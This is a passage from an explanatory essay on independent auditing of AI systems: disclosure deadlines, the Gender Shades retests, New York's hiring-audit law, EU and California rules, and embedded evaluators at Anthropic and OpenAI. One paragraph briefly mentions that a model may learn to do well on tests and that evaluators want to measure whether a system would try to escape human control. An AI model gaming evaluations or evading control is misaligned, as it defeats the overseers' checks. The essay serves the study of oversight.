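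Computer security researchers have worked this way for decades. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security holes in other companies' software, usually gives the company 90 days to fix a hole before publishing the details. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University gives 45 days. A delay makes sense for security holes because attackers can use the details.

Nobody can exploit a chatbot's failure to recognise a heart attack, and patients can protect themselves straight away by not relying on the chatbot for such symptoms. So the doctor has good reason to set a much shorter deadline, perhaps two weeks, and to report the fault simultaneously to the developer and the hospitals that use the chatbot. Longpre and colleagues, who called for legal protection for testers, also want a shared centre that would pass reports to every company affected, because a prompt that makes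 one model fail often makes others fail too.

The doctor should send only enough examples to make the failure mode clear and keep the rest for a retest. The developer should be free to comment on the draft, and the doctor can print its reply, but the doctor shouldn't need the developer's approval for the text.

When the deadline passes, the doctor should publish whether or not the developer has answered. A short extension may be reasonable if a repair is nearly ready and the developer has already warned its users. If the details could help someone do harm, as with a prompt that extracts instructions for making a weapon, the assessor can describe the fault and its severity but leave out the prompt. They should also keep dated copies of every message. When Babylon and David Watkins disagreed in public about who had turned down a meeting, readers had little evidence beyond each side's word.

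### Does naming companies work?

The best evidence that publicity gets AI faults fixed comes from tests of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each product was wrong about fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

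Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publication, then named all three. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the companies' updated products. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019):

| Company | Named in the first study? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Errors on everyone, August 2018 |
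|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The comparison isn't an experiment. The researchers didn't pick the first three companies at random, and nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017. Those two might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The follow-up also used the same photographs, so the named companies could have tuned their products to do well on them. Photographs of different people would have been a better test of whether the improvement was general.

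Even so, publicity probably caused much of the improvement. The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points in little more than a year. If general progress in the technology had been the main cause, it should also have helped Amazon, which had not been named, but Amazon's error rate in 2018 was close to those of Face++ and IBM in 2017.

This kind of fault was also easy to embarrass a company with, because anyone could understand it. Fixing it didn't require months of work by customers, as replacing a hospital's sepsis program does. Even so, companies that were named didn't always admit the fault quickly. Amazon objected that the researchers had tested its software for analysing faces, not its separate feature for identifying people, and that they hadn't used the latest version.

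### Retesting a repair

Suppose the developer announces that it has fixed the chatbot, which used to fail on 20% of messages that didn't mention chest pain. The doctor writes 30 new stories of this kind, and the chatbot passes all of them. An unrepaired chatbot would pass all 30 only about 0.1% of the time (0.8³⁰), so the chatbot has clearly improved. But it could still be failing as many as 9.5% of such patients (the 95% upper bound), and the doctor would need 59 passes in a row to bring that bound below 5%.

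The doctor should also rerun the original cases. If the chatbot now passes those but fails many of the new ones, the developer has probably corrected the reported answers without fixing the underlying fault.

A developer can also stop a chatbot from missing emergencies by making it send almost everyone to hospital. The retest therefore needs to include patients who can safely stay at home, to check whether the chatbot now sends them to hospital too. If the repair works, the doctor should add the new result and its date to the original report, so that anyone who finds the old result also sees the new one. Companies have less reason to fix faults if the bad result still counts against them after a repair.

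### What governments can enforce

New York City was among the first places to require outside audits of AI by law. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. An independent auditor must examine the software every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

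The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software, unless another discrimination law prohibited it.

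For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 373 employers without an audit report hadn't necessarily broken the law, because some may not use such software. The law also applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

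The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one breach, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies.

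So a legal duty to publish an audit may achieve little if officials wait for the public to report employers that don't. A stronger law would require every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such software. Officials could then check a random sample, much as the back-checks did in Gujarat.

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the code of practice that spells out the use of outside evaluators is voluntary, and it exempts companies that can't find qualified ones.

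Much therefore depends on who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, proposes a system for scoring evaluators. They would need expertise in the relevant danger, skill in testing models, and freedom from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission's AI Office discussed the proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July and may still change it. Published scores would at least make it harder for a company to claim that no suitable evaluator was available.

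Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches. Under SB 813 as introduced, private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm their models caused. AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state and would let the public report misconduct by them. SB 813 gives developers a reason to seek an assessment, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Gujarat had the same problem with auditors whom factories chose and paid.

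The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey of American proposals, reports that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Legislators can require an assessment before anyone knows how to do it well.

Sometimes an older law is enough, because officials can use it to make a company defend a figure it advertises. Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated, concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate, and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to disclose how it calculates any such figure it advertises. By the rule of three, supporting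 a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent tests with no severe hallucinations.

### What the largest AI companies have promised

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a pledge, not a statute. The companies that signed it promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. According to Desai, it also calls for the companies' own teams to address the risks found, with an independent board committee overseeing them. This at least provides a way for findings to lead to fixes. But because there is no agreed definition of independence, companies still have a lot of control over who looks for the risks.

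Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR was starting to get employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams.

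METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported. Under the previous terms, Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of its risk report altogether. Anthropic can still require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides which material falls into them. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

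OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each can investigate only within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The AI Evaluator Forum had set out what such arrangements would need before either company announced its terms. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. It lists five conditions:

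1. The company doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on the findings. The evaluator has full editorial control.
2. Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they can publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company gets only a limited time to redact, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
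4. The company doesn't retaliate over unwelcome findings, and the evaluator's funding is secure even if it reports some.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, including private conversations with employees.

Some of the signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which stand to gain from embedded evaluation, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. The signatories describe embedded evaluation as supplementing, not replacing, wider access for independent researchers.

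Anthropic is using several evaluators, as the second of these conditions requires. But one of them is the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a large partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. That is hard to reconcile with the first condition, even if Accenture's evaluators have no part in the sales.

### Redaction and the fear of capture

AI companies have serious reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic mentions commercially sensitive details about computing and training, and information that would help malicious actors. A full account of how to get past a model's safeguards, for example, could do more harm than good.

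The difficulty is that the company itself decides which of its secrets the rule allows it to redact. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ruled out redacting a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor Krywko interviewed, still expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose.

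Chiodo's position seems too strict, because no company would open its records on those terms. A more workable safeguard is to show readers where the gaps are. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds much wider than a few categories fixed in advance.

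Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that hidden evidence may matter more in AI than in accounting. Accountants have settled standards, so readers of their reports know roughly what a clean opinion means. AI evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on existing tests. If evaluators publish only a judgement, other researchers can't criticise the reasoning, and the field will develop proper standards more slowly.

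Embedded assessors may also come to see things as the company does, which critics call capture. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks and almost become friends with the staff. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. They probably couldn't get that access without some of the friendliness that worries him.

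Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

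The record so far doesn't suggest that METR has gone easy on Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues sharply criticised the company's risk report while Anthropic still had a veto. But they did so before anyone from METR worked on site, so we can't tell from this how a year there will affect METR's judgement. Rotating the staff would help, as would having a second organisation that has never worked on site check a sample of the conclusions.

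The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners represent an agency that can penalise the bank. METR can do little more than publish what it finds. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Until a government acts, Anthropic can narrow or end the arrangement and has no legal duty to fix the faults the evaluators find.

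### What a customer can put in a contract

Embedded assessors mostly study catastrophic risks at a few very large companies, so they are unlikely to notice that a hospital's chatbot mishandles jaw pain. The hospital can protect its patients by writing some duties into the purchase contract, which a court can enforce:

- The developer tells the hospital before it changes the model or its instructions.
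- The hospital may have outsiders test the chatbot at any time and publish the results.
- Once two independent clinicians confirm a dangerous failure mode, the developer has 30 days to repair it, and the hospital can switch off the affected feature in the meantime.
- A retest on private cases decides whether the repair has worked.
- If it hasn't, the hospital can leave without a penalty and take its records with it.

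It's best to ask for these terms before signing, while the developer still wants the sale. Once staff depend on the chatbot, a threat to leave is much less convincing. A single small hospital may not get all these terms, but a group that buys together has a better chance. The right to publish may matter most to everyone else, because published findings let the next hospital learn about the jaw pain fault before it buys.
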